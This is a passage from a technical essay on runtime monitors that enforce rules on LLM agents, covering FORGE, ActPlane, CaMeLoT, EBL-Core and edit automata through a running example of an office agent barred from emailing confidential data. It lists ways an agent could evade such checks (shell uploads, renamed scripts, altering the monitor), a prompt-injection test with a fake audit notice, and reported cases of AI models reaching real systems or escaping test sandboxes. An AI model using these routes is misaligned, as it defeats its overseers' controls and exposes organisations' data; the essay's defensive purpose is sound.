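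An attacker can also corrupt a value without violating any policy. If a hostile page contains false figures and the user asked for a summary, the summary may repeat them. The interpreter tracks that the text is untrusted but cannot determine whether it is true.

Even a trusted request can lead to a plan that violates policy. Nikolaou and colleagues simulated a security team whose policy requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In the simulation, a user said that time was short and asked the agent to skip the approval. CaMeL's usual policies cover a single call and the origin of its arguments, so they don't naturally express rules such as "approval must come earlier" or "every open ticket must eventually be closed".

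The CaMeLoT system checks such rules before the program runs. It turns the program into a finite diagram of states and uses a tool called nuXmv to explore every path through it. The diagram allows each loop to repeat any number of times, which can cause CaMeLoT to reject a safe plan but doesn't hide a violation. If nuXmv finds a forbidden path, the planning model receives a description of it and tries to repair the program.

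CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies as checks that run before the agent does. Most of the others depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL's checks are still needed. In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team designed the rules to exceed what CaMeL can express, so the result is better evidence of how the two rule languages differ than of how often real plans go wrong.

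### The case for proof as the main assurance

The proofs so far concern tool calls. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose proofs about the effects of AI systems on the world. They argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee that the systems are safe.

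The case for proving compliance begins with a weakness of testing, which can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Someone could plant a trigger in a model so that testers have no practical way to discover it. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, or meet situations after release that the testers never imagined. Adversaries will look for inputs that the testers missed.

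They compare AI systems to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Society already demands strong evidence that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe, and they see no reason to demand less for AI systems that could do as much damage. The comparison is fair as a case for theory, but it leaves out the possibility that an AI system might search for weaknesses in its safeguards.

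A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

"Safety" here means any important requirement, including some hyperproperties, so it is broader than in "safety property". The guarantee doesn't require understanding how the AI system works inside, as long as the verifier can establish that the system's outputs are acceptable.

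Soteria resembles this proposal on a smaller scale, with tool contracts as the world model, formulas as the specification and Dafny as the verifier. A rule about emails covers only what the agent does. Proving that "no client suffers harm from an email" would also need a model of the clients, because harm depends on what happens after the email is sent.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

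The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately, and a small error in a model of the economy or of human behaviour could make a proof worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may not be able to model such systems by hand, and suggest using AI to help build models that people can inspect. They give three replies to the claim that sufficiently accurate models are impossible even in principle.

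They say that the guarantee can take uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is safe according to the model should stay safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model's error rate per step, ε, is one in a million, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees compliance with 99.9% probability, but this falls to 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula therefore accounts for a poor model, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε, and the evidence would have to come largely from observation and testing.

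They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would itself need to predict the world reliably. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict how one successful plan will unfold, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. Verifiers also need a model they can inspect, so one hidden inside a dangerous AI doesn't help them.

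Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. A company that relies on testing assumes that future use will resemble the tests. Writing down a world model lets others examine and challenge such assumptions, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't make the model accurate.

One proposal for handling human behaviour is to use a model that allows a whole set of possible actions instead of predicting one, with a proof that covers them all. This works if safety doesn't depend much on what people do. But if an agent emails a client, for example, and the model allows the client to do anything with the email, hardly any email can be proven harmless.

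### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is hard to specify for a chatbot. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of the model, and nobody has one for opaque systems.

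They answer that many applications need only a narrower definition. Engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay within a region or that a robot must avoid collisions, and they could similarly limit how dangerous a medical research system's proposed molecules may be. For broader ideas, a specification could combine formal logic with learned components that recognise human concepts, or use several definitions at once to reflect uncertainty about the right one. But a learned component brings back the risk of misjudgement, because the proof would show only that the system avoids what the component classifies as harm.

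These replies make a good case for proof where people can describe both the environment and the forbidden effects fairly completely. They give much less reason to expect a useful guarantee for a general assistant that advises people on anything. The office rule is closer to the first case, since it concerns a few tools and does not mention harm.

### Checking the assumptions during the run

A proof depends on its model of the world, and a monitor can compare that model with what happens. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that people be able to monitor the relevant parts of a world model while the system runs. Engineers of software-controlled machines already have methods for this.

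ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, starts from a proof about a model of a controller and the physical process it controls. It uses the model to derive conditions that a program can test with measurements during the run. As long as the conditions hold, the model allows the observed behaviour, so the proof still applies. When they fail, a fallback action takes over.

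Take a tank that holds m litres and currently contains x. A controller chooses the inflow f, in litres per second, and chooses again after at most T seconds. The tank can't overflow before the next choice if

f ≤ (m − x) / T

because even after the full T seconds, the level is at most x + fT ≤ m. With a 100-litre tank at 90 litres and T = 2, the controller may choose up to 5 litres per second. A monitor can reject anything higher, which means that the proof still holds if the engineers replace the controller with a neural network.

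The proof also assumes that the level changes only through this inflow. If the controller chooses 4 litres per second, the tank should contain 98 litres two seconds later. If the sensor reads 99.5 instead, the tank hasn't overflowed, but the model is wrong, perhaps because a valve is faulty or another pipe is feeding the tank. The monitor can report this and trigger the fallback before the rule is broken. The model has to allow for sensor error, or ordinary noise would cause constant alarms.

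The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that does the normal work with a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify. A decision program monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

In the tank example, the simple controller might close the valve. If closing takes three seconds and up to 5 litres per second flow in meanwhile, the decision program has to switch while at least 15 litres of space remain, plus whatever could flow in before its next check. A monitor that waited for the tank to reach 100 litres would detect the problem too late to prevent it. Engineers can prove the tank safe without proving anything about the complex controller, but they have to verify the simple controller and the switching rule.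 They also have to know the inflow limit, because closing the valve may not be enough if a second pipe is filling the tank.

Soteria applies the same idea as ModelPlex when it compares tool results with contracts. The company could extend this to the office agent by comparing the mail server's delivery log with the addresses in the agent's calls, which would test the assumption that `send_email` delivers each message only to the addresses in its call. Such comparisons work only for recorded events. If the agent sends data through a route that neither the executor nor any log covers, the monitor has nothing to compare with the model, and every check will appear to pass.

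## Checking every action before it takes effect

The guarantee that Palumbo and colleagues give for FORGE depends on complete mediation and faithful observation, as does the first section's proof about the office rule. If both hold, a forbidden email can't leave the company. Complete mediation means that the monitor evaluates the email before it is sent. Faithful observation means that the monitor has the right facts, so the rules produce a denial, and the executor doesn't release denied calls.

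Neither assumption is true by default, so a company that wants its rule to hold has to make both true and keep them true as the agent's tools change.

### What goes wrong without each condition

If complete mediation fails, an action takes effect without a verdict. The office agent could run `curl` through `run_shell` to upload the merger plan to an outside server. A monitor attached only to `read_file` and `send_email` would stay in the *clean* state.

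If faithful observation fails, the monitor applies its rules to the wrong facts. Suppose the company sold a subsidiary last month, but the subsidiary's staff are still marked as insiders in its address list. The agent reads the merger plan and emails a summary to one of those staff. Both calls go through the monitor, and its four lines run exactly as written, but the email is allowed because the recipient is marked as an insider, so the summary goes to another company.

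Facts are especially uncertain when a language model supplies them. Palumbo and colleagues give an example using OpenClaw, a framework in which one personal agent serves several people through different messaging channels. A manager asks whether the agent's owner, Alex, is free this week. The reply is allowed to give times but not reasons, and FORGE uses a language model to check whether a draft breaks that rule. In their example, the model catches a draft that mentions doctor's appointments. A cleverly worded draft could escape detection, and Palumbo and colleagues describe the model's error rate under attack as an open problem.

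The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover policies that permit actions that could compromise the monitor, such as changing its rules. That exclusion could easily apply to an agent with `run_shell`. If the agent's commands run under the same account as the monitor, one command could delete the Datalog file. The monitor should therefore run under a different account or on a different machine.

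### Every path to the same effect

An agent can often produce the same effect in several ways, so checking the obvious one isn't enough. Li and colleagues, who built SpecHarness, turn this into a condition called closure. Let a be an action, such as sending data outside the company, and let π be any path available to the agent. Write π ∼ a if π can produce the same effect as a. Then:

a is closed ⇔ for every available π, π ∼ a ⇒ Checked(π, a) or Denied(π)

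Checked(π, a) means the path goes through the same authorization as the action itself, so a weaker check doesn't count. Denied(π) means the agent can't use the path. Denial is often the practical choice because some paths are too hard to check.

Here is how the company might close the action "send something outside".

| Path out of the company | How to close it |
|---|---|
| A `send_email` call | Check every call |
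| `curl` in a `run_shell` command | Give the shell no network access |
| A script that the agent wrote earlier and now starts from the shell | The same, if the restriction covers every process that the shell starts |
| A file saved in a folder that a client can open | Stop the agent's account from writing there |
| The agent's final reply, if a client reads it | Check the reply before delivery |

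Searching each shell command for words such as `curl` doesn't stop the agent from making network requests. It could make a request in Python instead, or put the `curl` command in a file called `tidy_up.sh` and run that. Removing network access blocks all of these requests because it doesn't depend on the command's wording.

With this restriction, the agent can no longer download software from the shell. The company could instead send all of the shell's traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards network requests, and have the monitor check each request before the proxy forwards it. This takes more work than blocking the traffic, but it keeps the shell more useful.

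Reads need the same treatment because the office rule also depends on them. The command `cat merger_plan` opens the file without a `read_file` call, so the monitor stays in *clean* and later allows an email that it should refuse. The company can run the shell under an account that can't open confidential files. Or it can set the monitor to treat every shell command as a confidential read, which is safe but blocks outside email much sooner.

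Some paths don't involve a tool. All of an OpenClaw agent's conversations share one memory, so something Alex mentioned in private about his health could turn up in a reply to his manager. Palumbo and colleagues removed this path instead of checking it. They divided the agent into four agents with separate memories and files. These agents can communicate only through one tool, and FORGE checks the calls to it. The policy permits four of the 12 directions in which one agent could query another.

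### Tests that reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the test instructions in each case described the environment as simulated and without internet access. The environment did have internet access, which Anthropic attributed to a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The company's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), links the incidents to the evaluation environment of Irregular, an outside firm that runs tests for Anthropic.

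The sentence about internet access described a boundary, but the network configuration determined where the models could connect. The sentence may even have made matters worse, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to treat an unfamiliar server as somebody's property.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found the three incidents in six of them. This small share is weak evidence of how well the boundary worked, because in many of the other runs the model may never have tried to cross it.

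A simple test can detect this kind of error. Before an evaluation starts, a program inside the environment tries to connect to an outside address, and the evaluation goes ahead only if the connection fails. The office company could run the same test by using `curl` from `run_shell` to contact a server it owns, and could repeat it after every configuration change.

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI reported a different kind of failure on 21 July. OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and data. The `curl` test would not have revealed this flaw, because an ordinary connection attempt would have failed as expected. The closure condition covers every available path, including undiscovered ones, so no audit can fully establish it. That is a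 good reason to put more than one barrier between an agent and a serious effect.

### How FORGE checks one email

In event 5 of the violating run, the agent tries to email the price list to the client after reading the merger plan. The company uses the Datalog rules that deny any outside send that depends on a confidential read.

1. *Intercept.* FORGE's code in the agent's software suspends the email call.
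2. *Find the source.* FORGE identifies the model's message that requested the email. The merger plan was in the model's history when it wrote that message, so FORGE's record of events links the message to the plan.
3. *Wait for the record.* The policy engine works from its own copy of the record, which can lag behind. Each update has a sequence number. If the plan's contents arrived as update 41 and the model's message as update 42, the engine delays its decision until its copy has reached 42.
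4. *Assemble the facts.* FORGE combines facts about the call, about the events behind it, and about the person or program on whose behalf the agent is acting. The engine verifies that identity from a credential, such as a certificate, and doesn't rely on the agent's software to report it.
5. *Evaluate.* The engine derives every conclusion that follows from the facts and the rules.
6. *Release or block.* If the rules deny the call, it never reaches the mail tool. A denial overrides a permission, and a default set by the company applies if the rules produce neither.

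In simplified form, with m as the model's message, steps 4 and 5 look like this:

```
ExternalSend(e5).   ConfidentialRead(e3).
DependsOn(e5, m).   DependsOn(m, e3).

HasSecret(e3), so HasSecret(m), so HasSecret(e5), so Deny(e5).
```

The rule fails without step 3. If the engine evaluated the email when its copy had reached only update 40, it would have no fact about the plan. Datalog treats missing facts as false, so the rule would not deny the call. An agent that read a file and sent an email quickly enough could then break the rule by accident.

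The waiting works only if FORGE records each event before anything else can use it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a function starts several tasks at once and some of them send messages that FORGE doesn't record separately. The engine could then make a decision based on an incomplete record.

### What FORGE prevented and what it cost

One of FORGE's tests closely resembles the office. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini can read classified files and send email. A user asks it to summarise what the files say about another company, and one file contains a fake compliance-audit notice that tells the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". With only a written instruction against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all 5 trials. Under FORGE, the agent did not send the plans in 5 trials with any of three policy configurations, and it still completed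 a separate harmless task every time.

Under the policy that combines untrusted input with sensitive data, the agent tried to send the forbidden email six times in five trials. FORGE blocked all six attempts but didn't make the agent more cautious.

Success in five trials proves little by itself, because a system that leaked in 40% of runs would still have an 8% chance of five clean trials. The mechanism is stronger evidence, because the same facts and rules always produce the same verdict. The trials mainly confirm that the team connected FORGE correctly to this agent's tools.

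The table shows this test and the others. MALADE is a group of agents that need approval before they look up drug safety data. τ²-Bench is a set of customer-service tasks, which the team ran with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The times are means per run.

| Test | Runs per condition | Without FORGE | With FORGE | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing secret plans | 5 | 5 leaks | 0 leaks | 5.3 → 7.6 to 11.1 |
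| MALADE | 15 | 40 unapproved lookups | 0 unapproved lookups | 59.4 → 67.3 |
| AgentDojo, attacked | 4,745 | 14.1% of attacks succeed | 0.9% of attacks succeed | 5.9 → 7.7 (with harmless runs) |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 600 | 74.7% of tasks completed | 81.5% of tasks completed | 67.1 → 70.7 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 1,368 | 86.3% of tasks completed | 87.4% of tasks completed | 63.8 → 63.6 |

The provenance rule that FORGE enforced on AgentDojo improved security but lowered the completion of harmless tasks from 83.7% to 62.5% (485 runs per condition). A much simpler defence asks a language model which tools the user's request needs and removes the rest. Agents with this filter completed 73.4% of the harmless tasks, while 3.1% of attacks succeeded. A company that can tolerate a few successful attacks might reasonably prefer the filter, but the filter depends on a model's choice of tools and gives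 no guarantee.

AgentDojo counted 43 successful attacks in the 4,745 attacked runs with FORGE. In 33 of them, FORGE had blocked every call that the attacker wanted, but the benchmark counted the attempt as a success. In the other 10, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final reply. FORGE didn't block these because a recommendation involves no tool call and FORGE didn't check final replies in this test.

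The customer-service results are more encouraging, because enforcement helped the agents complete their tasks. The airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one action. Where it blocked nothing, the completion rate was 84.8% with and without enforcement. GPT-5.2's completion rate on the airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

FORGE's guarantee covers only the formal policy. In the same experiment, the written policies also required the agent to make only one tool call at a time, but nobody had translated this rule into Datalog, so FORGE didn't enforce it. On the airline tasks, the agent broke the rule almost as often with FORGE (34.0% of turns with tool calls) as without it (34.5%).

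The check itself is fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Much of the added runtime comes from extra model calls after a refusal. Palumbo and colleagues report that median runtime on AgentDojo rose by about 6% and mean runtime by 30%, which suggests that most runs slowed very little and a minority took much longer.

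### Checks inside the operating system

FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries. Palumbo and colleagues state that it cannot intercept network connections that programs open in other ways.

In another FORGE demonstration, a coding agent may not run `git push`, the command that publishes code, until security scanners have passed every recent edit. The researchers say that planted instructions can't bypass this rule. But FORGE recognises a push by finding the words `git push` in the shell command. If the agent put the push in a script and ran `./release.sh`, the command would not contain those words, so FORGE would not recognise the push.

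*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so a check there also covers these actions when a script performs them. ActPlane runs on Linux and uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel.

ActPlane uses labels to track data. A process that reads a labeled file gets the file's label, and so does any file it then writes or process it starts. If the office agent used the shell to copy the merger plan to `notes.txt`, the copy would carry the plan's label, and a rule could block network connections from any process that later read it. The labels therefore help with faithful observation as well as complete mediation. They aren't removed automatically, so they build up over time, a problem known as label creep. Zheng and colleagues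 suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels, but a company with a confidentiality rule would have to prevent the agent from doing this on its own.

A rule in ActPlane can *block* an operation, *kill* the process responsible, or only *notify* the agent. Blocking refuses the operation before it happens, while killing ends the process afterwards, so blocking is better for keeping a secret. Killing `git commit` as soon as it starts may still prevent the commit, but killing a process that has already sent a merger plan over the network doesn't undo the leak.

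To compare ActPlane with other checks, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real software projects and generated five traces for each, 190 in total. For each rule, two traces complied and three broke it, either directly, through a script the agent had written earlier, or through a file with a harmless-looking purpose. A violation counted as handled only if the system stepped in and the agent then complied.

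| System | Violations handled, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly blocked, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The version in the fourth row detected 75.4% of violations, but it scored low because the agent got only a generic error and usually failed to correct itself. The detection rate is a better measure of mediation than the score. The full ActPlane system detected 77.2% of violations, compared with 34% to 40% for the three systems that work on tool calls. Those three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost no violations hidden in a harmless-looking file.

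The overall gap depends partly on the benchmark, which the team designed to include indirect paths. Two thirds of the violations use one, so the gap would be smaller for an agent that rarely writes scripts. ActPlane also missed almost a quarter of the violations, although every one involves the kernel. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to rules that were too narrow. A language model had translated the rules from ordinary English. When it received evidence about the 28 unhandled cases and could revise each rule once, it fixed 26 of them. The team tested the revised rules on the same traces, so the success rate would probably be lower on new cases.

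ActPlane was also tested on 361 workplace tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark in which completing the task requires doing something unsafe. Without enforcement, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. Some of the remaining 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane isn't designed to evaluate. In others, the effect happened inside another service, such as a database, through a path ActPlane didn't check. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

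The checks added little time. With 32 rules loaded, recorded agent work took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the increase stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these runs, so the figures exclude the time an agent needs to recover from a refusal.

### Choosing where to check

A check in the operating system covers more paths than one on tool calls, but it has less information about each action. If the office agent emails the director and then the client, the kernel handles two encrypted connections to the same mail server. It can't tell which message goes outside the company, so it would have to block both or neither. A check on tool calls could block only the email to the client, because each call names the recipient.

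The company can also check at the network or through credentials, the passwords and keys that let a program use a service.

| Checkpoint | Information available | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool, its arguments and the conversation so far | Whatever a tool or script does once it has started |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections used by any process on the machine | The meaning of encrypted messages, and effects inside other services |
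| Network | The destination of each connection and the amount of data | Local reads, and data sent through a permitted service |
| Credentials | Which account is making a request and what it may do | Services that need no login, and misuse of rights that the agent does have |

The checks have different gaps, so one can catch what another misses. The office company could use the monitor to allow or block each `send_email` call, since only that check has access to the recipient. It could then block the shell from reaching the network or confidential files. Only the executor would have the mail password, so the mail server would refuse any script that contacted it directly.

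FORGE can add a credential to a web request after the policy engine has approved the request, so the agent never needs to hold the credential. If the agent finds a route around FORGE, its request arrives without the credential and the service rejects it. This doesn't help with a public file-sharing site that accepts uploads from anyone, so the company still needs the network restriction.

Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules that developers had given coding agents in the instruction files of 64 popular projects. The operating system's kernel could in principle enforce 607 of them (45%). Another 38% concerned the contents of files, such as a preferred coding style, and 17% concerned matters such as tone or explaining a decision.

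### Between the check and the effect

Even if every action passes through the monitor, something can change between the monitor's decision and the action's effect. Suppose the monitor approves an email to the client with `prices.pdf` attached. Before the mail tool opens the attachment a second later, another process replaces the file's contents with the merger plan, so the tool sends the client a document the monitor never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

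The office rule has such a gap even without an attacker. An agent might ask to email the client and read the merger plan in the same turn, as the airline agents often did with their calls. The monitor checks the email first, while in the *clean* state, and allows it. It then allows the read and moves to *exposed*. If the mail server is so slow that the email leaves after the file has opened, the run breaks the rule, even though both verdicts were correct when the monitor gave them.

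One remedy is for the monitor to wait until each call has finished before evaluating the next. Another is to decide whether to allow an operation as it happens. With ActPlane's block rules, the kernel evaluates the rule while processing the request to open a file or make a connection, which leaves no gap between the check and the operation.

Neither remedy suits an action that has to wait, such as a payment that needs a manager's approval. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose tying each approval to one exact action. They work for a security company, and their design, EBL-Core, has roughly these steps:

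1. The system writes out the proposed action in a standard form with every detail filled in, such as the amount and the recipient of a payment.
2. It evaluates that version against the policies and the evidence they require. Local policies can add requirements to a basic policy but can't remove any.
3. It records the decision together with the exact inputs behind it.
4. If the decision is to allow, the system can issue a grant, which permits that action once.
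5. When the action is about to take effect, the system checks the grant and the current conditions again and marks the grant as used.

If the office company applied this to email, the standard form would include the attachment's contents, so the email with the swapped file would no longer match its grant. The second check would also catch a change in the agent's state. If the agent read the merger plan while an email to a client was waiting for approval, the system would refuse the email at step 5. An agent that tried to make an approved payment twice would fail the second time.

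EBL-Core is also stricter than Datalog about missing facts. If required evidence is missing, out of date or contradicted by other evidence, the system treats the requirement as unmet. It would therefore hold up the email if a file had no label.

The evidence for the design is limited to a small prototype for financial transfers. The prototype gave the expected result in 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues say these results don't show that the design is ready for real use.

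The paper also says that EBL-Core doesn't establish complete mediation. A grant controls a payment only if the bank refuses payments without one. If the agent could also log in with an ordinary password and transfer the money, it wouldn't need a grant. The part of the system that makes the payment must also send exactly the amount in the grant to the recipient it names, which the grant itself can't ensure.

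## Choosing the response to an attempted violation

At event 5 of the violating run, the office agent has read the merger plan and asks to email the client. The monitor denies the call and the executor refuses it, but the company could respond to the attempt in other ways. The table shows how each of seven responses would handle that email.

| Response | What happens to the email | When the response fits |
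|---|---|---|
| End the run | It never leaves, and the agent does nothing more | An attacker may control the agent, and stopping is safe |
| Block and explain | It never leaves, and the agent carries on with the reason for the refusal | The agent can probably finish its work another way |
| Ask a person | It waits until someone approves or rejects it | Such cases are rare and need judgement |
| Substitute another action | The executor saves it as a draft | A safe action serves much the same purpose |
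| Hold it back | It waits until the monitor can tell whether the run complies | Nobody needs the result in the meantime |
| Undo it afterwards | It leaves, and the company tries to reverse the effects | The effects are reversible, which rules out most emails |
| Only record it | It leaves, and the log shows a violation | The harm is small, or the company can't intercept the action |

### Two demands on any response

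Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, set two requirements for enforcing a rule. Let σ be the run the agent attempts, and E(σ) the run that takes effect after the monitor intervenes. P is still the set of permitted runs.

- *Soundness:* E(σ) ∈ P for every σ. Whatever takes effect obeys the rule.
- *Transparency:* σ ∈ P ⇒ E(σ) ≅ σ. The monitor leaves a compliant run unchanged, apart from differences that don't matter.

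The company has to define the equivalence ≅. For the office rule, ≅ could ignore how long each call took, but not the order of reads and sends, because the rule depends on that order.

A monitor can be sound simply by ending every run before its first action, or transparent simply by never intervening. Undoing or recording a violation isn't sound, because the violating action, such as sending an email, takes effect first.

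The two demands do not specify what should happen to a violating run. The monitor may remove event 5, end the run there, or cancel all of the agent's work, and what remains obeys the rule in each case. The choice depends on what the company needs and fears from the agent.

### Blocking, ending and asking

Blocking with an explanation usually preserves the most work. For example, the agent can tell the employee that the price list has to go out in a separate run. After a block, Soteria also gives the agent an outline of the remaining steps.

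However, an agent under an attacker's control can use the explanation to find another route. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy warn in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that restrictions can push even ordinary agents onto paths nobody anticipated. If an agent keeps trying to reach the same forbidden result, the company has good reason to end the run. Ending it is a poor choice when stopping is dangerous, as it would be for a car in moving traffic.

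A person can recognise an exception that no rule covers, but Kaptein and colleagues describe several limits of human approval. A large group of agents can produce more requests than people can review properly, and a reviewer with a long transcript and little time may approve almost anything. Earlier steps may already have broken a rule by the time the request arrives, and an attacker can lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look harmless.

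They conclude that a policy should decide when to ask and what to show. The office monitor could show the reviewer only the recipient, the attachment and the earlier read of the merger plan. They argue from examples and report no experiments, so they don't show how much a better summary would help.

### A purchase that waits for its payment

Suppose the office agent can order supplies from the company's stockroom with `order(n)` and pay from a department's budget with `pay(n)`. The rule requires a payment of the same amount after every order. A run that contains only `order(12)` breaks the rule, but appending `pay(12)` makes the run comply, so the rule is not a safety property.

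By Schneider's theorem, a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions can't enforce this property exactly. An *edit automaton* can *suppress* an action, which removes it from the run that takes effect, and *insert* an action of its own. By doing both, it can hold an order back and enter it later.

| Agent's request | Monitor's response | Entries in the company's databases |
|---|---|---|
| `order(12)` | Suppresses the order and tells the agent that it succeeded | None |
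| `pay(12)` | Confirms that the budget covers the payment, then enters both | `order(12)`, `pay(12)` |
| `order(5)` | Suppresses the order and tells the agent that it succeeded | `order(12)`, `pay(12)` |
| None, because the run ends | Discards the second order | `order(12)`, `pay(12)` |

The databases never contain an unpaid order. If the agent had stopped after the second row, its run would have been compliant, and the monitor would have left it unchanged except for a delay. Ligatti and colleagues compare this technique to database transactions, which keep intended changes in a separate file until all of them can take effect together.

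In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker give a similar automaton for a market where customers take apples and pay for them. Customers may also pay first and browse before taking the apples. The monitor holds the payment until they take the apples, so "pay, browse, take" becomes "browse, take, pay". The result obeys the rule, but the monitor has reordered a run that was already compliant, so the enforcement is transparent only if the two orders are equivalent. Bauer and colleagues call enforcement *conservative* when it guarantees soundness without transparency.

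### What edit automata can enforce

Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that meets three conditions. The rule must permit the empty run, a program must be able to decide whether a finite run complies, and for every endless run σ:

σ ∈ P ⇔ infinitely many finite beginnings of σ are in P

A rule that satisfies this formula is called a *renewal property*. The monitor holds actions until the run so far complies, then releases them and starts holding again. A permitted endless run keeps reaching points where it complies, so the monitor eventually releases every action. If the run is forbidden, it eventually stops reaching such points, and the monitor releases nothing after the last one.

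Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. One such liveness property is the rule that an agent that takes any action must eventually write an audit entry. The monitor enforces this rule by holding all the agent's actions until the agent requests the entry.

The monitor still cannot enforce other liveness properties. Suppose an agent must eventually close every support ticket it opens, and it always opens the next ticket before closing the previous one. If it works forever, it closes every ticket and complies. But at least one ticket is open at every moment after the start, so the monitor can never release anything.

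This problem does not arise if every run ends. An edit automaton could then enforce any rule about single runs that meets the other two conditions, because it could hold all the agent's actions until the agent finished and then check the whole run. Few agents could work this way, since they would never receive the real results of their actions.

The extra power comes mainly from delaying actions. Bauer and colleagues first studied monitors that had to output each action of a compliant run immediately. Under this restriction, an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program might take any sequence of actions.

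Insertion can still help if the monitor has more information about how runs end. For example, an agent might lock a shared spreadsheet and have to unlock it before finishing. If every run ends with a stop signal, the monitor can wait for that signal and insert the missing unlock without delaying any of the agent's work.

### When an action cannot wait

The purchase example works because the company controls both databases. Buying from an outside supplier creates several problems:

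- The supplier may issue an order number that the payment has to quote. The monitor can't invent a valid number, so the order waits for the payment while the payment waits for the order.
- The price may rise, or the last item may sell, while the monitor holds the order.
- A bank can confirm a completed payment only after receiving it. If the monitor releases the payment first, the supplier may then refuse the order.
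- The monitor may be unable to insert an action because it lacks the necessary password or signing key.

Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example of an action that a monitor cannot simulate. A monitor can't hold back a message until it has seen what the agent does with the reply, because the recipient can't reply to a message that was never delivered.

A false report of success also causes trouble inside the company. After the response in the first row of the table, the agent might tell the employee that the supplies are on their way. That would be untrue, so the monitor would have to hold that message too. Reporting the order as "pending" avoids this false message and lets the agent plan around the delay. Bauer and colleagues note that a program must be told when a monitor has changed its actions so that the program can recover.

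Sometimes the outside service offers a step that is easy to cancel. With many card payments, for example, the seller can reserve the money first and collect it when the goods are ready. If the service doesn't offer such a step, the company can enforce a stricter rule, "place no order before a confirmed payment". This is a safety property, but it rules out suppliers who require an order before payment.

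### Undoing and recording

If an agent deletes a paragraph from a shared document, the company can restore the previous version. If the deletion violated a safety property, however, restoring the text doesn't repair the violation, because by definition no later event can. A company that relies on undoing edits has therefore adopted a different rule, such as "reverse every unauthorised edit before anyone publishes the document". It then has to keep the old version, detect the edit in time and make sure that the repair works. Restoring the text also doesn't help a colleague who has already acted on the shortened document.

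Recording a violation prevents nothing in the current run, but it may be the only option. Kaptein and colleagues point out that some outside suppliers of agents provide logs but no way to intercept actions. A company can also start by recording violations of a new rule, then enforce it once it no longer flags ordinary work.

### AgentSpec

A company rarely needs the same response for every rule. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, therefore let the author choose one for each. In their notation, a version of the office rule could look like this:

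```
rule @email_after_secret
trigger  SendEmail
check    is_external
         has_read_confidential
enforce  user_inspection
end
```

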